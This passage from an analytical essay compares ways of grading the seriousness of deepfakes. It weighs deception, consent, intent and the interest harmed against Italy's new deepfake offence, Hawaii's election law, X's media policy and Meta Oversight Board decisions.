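A rule that requires at least two yeses covers four combinations, including both of those. But it makes the grade of an intimate deepfake depend on motive. Suppose a man labels a sexual deepfake of a colleague as fake and shares it because he finds her attractive. His only yes is for lack of consent. PsyPost describes a survey in which 22% of people who had made sexual deepfakes, and 26% of those who had shared them, said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Some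 were probably playing down their malice, but they would tell a prosecutor the same thing.

A rule that requires a yes on only one criterion covers seven of the eight combinations, all except the film's. It would treat the birthday joke and the council's phone message as wrongs. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* proposes a rule based on consent alone, which covers four combinations. It would forbid using any real person's likeness without permission, including a public figure's. The institute accepts that there will be hard cases, such as a generated face that resembles someone by accident, and argues that they don't justify going without a clear default. But its rule would forbid every television sketch that uses a synthetic version of a politician without consent, and political satire is too common to count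 as a hard case.

The three criteria don't distinguish the colleague's sexual deepfake from a labelled sketch in which a synthetic prime minister sings about potholes. Neither item deceives anyone, neither person depicted agreed, and neither maker wanted to hurt anybody. Weighting the criteria doesn't help. If deception counted for 2 points, missing consent for 3 and intent for 4, each item would score 3. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which of the eight combinations of answers to punish, and all of them treat the two items alike, though few people would. In Kugler and Pace's survey, a label made other deepfakes seem much less wrong but made no difference to sexual ones.

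### Adding the interest and the injury

The sketch and the sexual image affect the person shown differently, so a grader also needs to know which interest an item invades and how badly. That interest largely determines whether deception, intent or consent matters most.

| Interest | Question that matters most | What raises the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual privacy | Did the person agree? | Realism, malice, circulation among people who know the victim |
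| Money | Would the item deceive someone into paying? | The size of the loss and the hardship it causes |
| Voting | Would it mislead voters about a checkable fact, such as the polling date? | The number of voters reached, and intent to keep them from voting |
| Reputation | Would viewers believe something damaging and false about a real person? | Lost work, threats, and knowledge that the item is fake |
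| Public safety | Would it mislead people who must act on it? | Danger and disruption |

On this scale, the colleague's deepfake starts with a serious grade because she never agreed to it, and the label does not lower that grade. The sketch gets the lowest grade because viewers know that the prime minister did not sing.

No test can generate this list of interests. Kirkpatrick points out that saying deepfakes are wrong when they harm people leaves open which kinds of harm count, so legislators and platforms have to choose. Listing interests separately from injuries does help with Öhman's undiscoverable image. The maker invades the woman's sexual privacy but causes her no injury, so the grade is low but not zero.

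Injury is hard to measure unless it is financial. View counts are an unreliable measure, because a video that twelve co-workers watch can damage a woman's life more than one that thousands of strangers scroll past. Injury also depends on local attitudes. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that people were more likely to blame and shun women over deepfakes, even when they knew the content was fake. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision about an Instagram post, experts warned that in some conservative communities a generated video of a clothed woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. A grader who looked only for nudity would miss the risk from such a video.

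Deception can also make a sexual deepfake worse. The interview study *There is nothing fake about the harm* describes damage to victims' wellbeing, safety and employment, and links much of their distress to having to show that the images were artificial. Crude fakes mostly don't impose that burden, which is a good reason to let realism raise the grade without making it a condition.

### How people judge seriousness

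Researchers can test which factors people use by asking them to judge short invented cases, called vignettes, that differ in one detail. The vignettes by Brigham and colleagues varied who made a synthetic video of the participant, what it showed and who saw it. In one version, a friend makes a video of the participant dancing and sends it to a group chat that includes the participant. In others, the friend posts it publicly or a stranger makes it. The participant had not consented in any version, so differences in consent cannot explain why participants objected more strongly to sharing and to sexual content.

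For *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but their views varied with who the target was, the target's relationship to the maker, and how the maker used the content.

Some of the variation looks like bias. Eaton et al. (2025) showed nearly 2,000 adults in the same three countries sexual deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. Participants thought that making and sharing the images harmed female victims more than male ones. This may partly reflect experience, since women in surveys report worse effects from image-based abuse. But a jury that assumes this could undervalue the injury to a particular boy, so the grade is better based on evidence about the actual victim. Judgments also vary with the grader's gender. In the ten-country survey by Umbach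 and colleagues, as summarised by Culture Reframed, men rated deepfake behaviour as less worthy of criminal punishment than women did.

Makers and victims also judge the harm themselves. In the interviews for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, makers commonly denied that they had hurt anyone. One thought the harmful cases were those where a malicious maker made the image look real. He graded by intent and deception and left out consent. A woman whose image someone had used called it "a very stupid joke that went too far". *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* interprets such remarks partly as a way of coping, so a victim's mild description is weak evidence that the harm was mild.

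No experiment appears to have varied deception, consent and intent together across several interests. The evidence therefore supports parts of a combined scale, particularly the special position of sexual images, better than it supports any exact ranking.

### Italy's deepfake offence

Some legislators have already combined the criteria. Italy's Law 132 of September 2025, published in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), added Article 612-quater to the Criminal Code. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by sharing images, video or voices that meet three conditions:

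1. Someone falsified or altered the material with AI.
2. The person harmed did not consent to the sharing.
3. The material could mislead people about whether it is genuine.

The Italian offence carries one to five years in prison. It requires deception, a lack of consent and actual harm. The text doesn't mention malice, though Italian law ordinarily requires intent for crimes of this class. The offence would suit the fake recording of the Pikesville principal better than the American offences did, because the harm need not be financial.

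The deception condition does not separate the potholes sketch from the colleague's deepfake. Both carry labels, so a court could find that neither would mislead anyone, and acquit both makers. A court might avoid acquitting the deepfake's maker by judging the image apart from its label, but it still could not convict someone whose sexual deepfake was too crude to deceive. According to the legal journal Giustizia Insieme, the new crime is in the part of the code on offences against moral freedom, which indicates the interest it protects. If that interest is a person's freedom to decide how others use their image, the deception condition is hard to justify for sexual material.

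Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, so victims can avoid a trial that would draw attention to the image. They can act without one if the victim cannot protect their interests because of age or infirmity, if the case is linked to certain other crimes, or if the target is a public authority and the offence concerns its functions. They could therefore prosecute someone for a fake of a mayor who had not complained. The article has no exception for satire, so courts would have to protect satire another way, perhaps by holding that the harm was not "unjust".

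The same law also sets penalties partly by the interest harmed. Interfering with a citizen's political rights by deception carries one to five years in prison, or two to six if the offender uses AI. Market rigging with AI carries two to seven. The increase for political deception depends on the use of AI itself, so a forged polling notice would be a more serious crime if it were made with a generator than if a person wrote it. A separate aggravating factor for crimes in general is easier to defend because it applies only if the AI was an insidious means, hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or made the consequences worse.

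### Hawaii's scale of penalties

Before a federal judge struck it down, Hawaii's election deepfake law had a scale with three steps. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii quotes it:

| Conduct | Class of offence |
|---|---|
| Distributing deceptive election media | Petty misdemeanour |
| Doing so within five years of an earlier conviction under the law | Misdemeanour |
| Doing so with intent to cause violence or bodily harm | Class C felony |

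In Hawaii these classes carry maximum terms of 30 days, one year and five years. The scale has two advantages. A court can check an earlier conviction in minutes, and intent to cause violence is a far narrower basis for a felony than intent to change votes.

But no step depends on how much damage the fake did. A first offender who misled 100,000 voters would commit a petty misdemeanour. Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, would have committed a more serious offence if she had posted a second unlabelled joke about the governor after being convicted for the first. Repetition is evidence that a warning has failed, so it is a sensible reason to increase the penalty for conduct that is already wrong, but it cannot make trivial conduct serious.

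### What platforms do

X, formerly Twitter, has used three yes-or-no questions since 2020. Fortune (2020) lists them: whether someone had significantly altered the media, whether the user shared it deceptively, and whether it threatened public safety or could cause harm. These also give eight combinations. X has narrowed its rule twice.

| Version | When X could act | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
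| 2020 | Alteration or deceptive sharing | 6 |
| Later policy | Alteration or deceptive sharing, plus likely confusion or serious harm | 3 |
| April 2025 | Deceptive sharing, plus possible confusion or serious harm | 2 |

The wording in between comes from Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy*. The current rule, in X's *Authenticity* (2025), still has separate headings for manipulated media and media shown out of context. But altered media breaks the rule only if the user shares it as authentic, and unaltered media breaks it if the user shares it deceptively, so alteration no longer affects the result. The rule covers a video of last year's flood posted as if it showed today's, but not a labelled parody.

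X bases penalties on severity and past violations. It may delete a post or lock an account for a first offence, and it permanently suspends accounts for severe ones. The policy does not define "severe", which leaves the hardest part of grading to X's staff. Under a more precise 2026 rule, users who post AI war videos without disclosing that they are AI-generated lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again, according to Fox Business' *X creators must disclose AI-generated armed conflict videos or face consequences*. X finds these posts partly through metadata, but the subject of the video and the user's record determine the penalty, which is aimed at people who post fake war footage for money.

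Meta's Oversight Board considers each case separately, but four recent decisions follow a pattern.

| Post | Interest | What the Board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reportedly AI-made video of a private woman in a revealing dress | Sexual privacy | Removal |
| Deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertising a gambling app | Money | Removal |
| AI video of damaged buildings in Haifa during the Israel–Iran conflict | Public safety | A "High Risk AI" label |
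| Altered video of a protest, with a high risk of deceiving the public | Public information | A "High-Risk" label |

Users viewed the Ronaldo advertisement more than 600,000 times, according to *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*, and Meta left it up despite more than 50 reports. The Haifa video had over 700,000 views. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that the account that posted it claimed to be a news outlet, but its owner was in the Philippines. Reach was similar in the two cases, so it doesn't explain why the Board wanted the advertisement removed and the Haifa video labeled. The interest at stake explains the difference, because a label can partly correct a false belief about a war, whereas a fraudulent advertisement has no legitimate use.

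The protest decision is more debatable. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* asks why a video likely to deceive the public during a major event should stay up. One answer is that removal would hide the evidence that someone was spreading it. The Board might have clarified where satire ends in a case about an AI video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, but it had to drop the case in May 2026 because the user deleted the post.

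In the case of the private woman, the Oversight Board held that a label would not be enough, because the harm comes from sharing and viewing such images, "not solely from misleading people as to their authenticity". Meta had concluded that the video might not show a real person, because no such person had reported it. A friend had reported it, but Meta said it could not verify reports from third parties and feared false claims against consenting adults. The Board replied that AI sexual impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It also recommended letting users name friends who can report for them.

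This presumption reverses the burden of proof on consent. That is reasonable for removing a video, because an adult who did consent loses little while she confirms it, but it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence. Even for removal, somebody has to establish that the video imitates a real person, and in this case the Board relied mainly on the friend's account.

### Whether graders would agree

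The more judgements a grade requires, the more chances graders have to disagree. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, pairs of researchers gave the same answer on whether a post was a deepfake 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Pairs agreed 91% of the time on whether a post showed the right kind of subject, such as a person or place, but κ was only 0.49. Almost every post met this criterion, so the pairs would have agreed on about 82% by chance. Chance agreement on the overall deepfake question was about 51%, and κ was 0.68.

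Suppose two moderators agreed 84% of the time on each of deception, consent and intent, and their disagreements were unrelated. They would agree on all three only 0.84³ ≈ 59% of the time. Consent and intent are usually harder to judge from a file than deception, so the real figure could be lower. Starting with the interest harmed reduces this problem. Moderators will usually agree that an image is sexual, and if consent alone then decides whether to remove it, consent is the only other criterion they need to agree on.

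### Five items graded twice

To compare the two approaches, suppose a technical grader gives an item one point for each of four features: someone used AI; the face, voice or scene is synthetic rather than merely edited; the result looks or sounds real; and the file has no visible label. Four of the five items below are familiar. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) describes the fifth, a video from May 2023. A Facebook user edited footage of Joe Biden giving his granddaughter an "I voted" sticker so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately.

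| Item | Technical score | Combined criteria | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong video call | 4 | Money; yes to all three questions; a loss of $25.6 million | Prosecution and repayment |
| Haifa video | 4 | Public safety; deceptive; no real person shown | Prominent label |
| Kohls's Harris video, under its original title | 4 | Reputation; the title reveals the joke | None |
| Crude fake nude of a classmate, labelled as fake | 2 | Sexual privacy; no consent; intent to humiliate | Immediate removal, and prosecution where the law allows |
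| Edited Biden video | 2 | Reputation; deceptive; no consent; motive unknown | Label |

The combined criteria sort these items into three levels, with the fraud and the fake nude at the top, the Haifa and Biden videos in the middle, and the parody at the bottom. Eight pairs of items fall on different levels. The technical score ranks one of those pairs the same way, ties four and reverses three, including the parody, which it puts above the fake nude. Because the items were chosen to include difficult cases, these counts show how far apart the two methods can be but not how often they disagree in practice.

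The combined criteria put a $25.6 million theft and a schoolgirl's humiliation on the same level but provide no common unit for comparing the two harms. Courts have the same difficulty when they sentence people for different crimes, and they manage it by using a separate scale for each offence.

The technical score is more consistent than the combined criteria only when the platform knows how the file was made. A platform that has only the file must rely on marks, which uploading often removes, and on detectors, which perform badly on new material. The combined criteria can be hard to apply consistently when they depend on intent. A moderator can see a nude image or a gambling advertisement at once, but may never learn why someone posted the Biden video. That is one reason to use intent to choose penalties and not to decide whether to label or remove.

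Technical features also allow early action, since a company can mark a file as it generates it. But an AI company can often identify the interest at stake just as early. If a user asks it to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph, the company can presume that she has not agreed and refuse before any image exists. Reputation is harder to protect in advance, because the same request could produce a comedy sketch or something meant to discredit the person.

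Prosecutors could charge the Hong Kong fraud under existing American law. A prosecution over the fake nude would be less certain, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires realism and a crude image may not qualify. A state that ordered users to label the Haifa and Biden videos would face the objections that defeated California's and Hawaii's laws, though Meta is free to label both. A state law requiring labels on every item with a technical score of 4 would also cover Kohls's parody, and judges in California and Hawaii have already rejected compulsory labels on political jokes.
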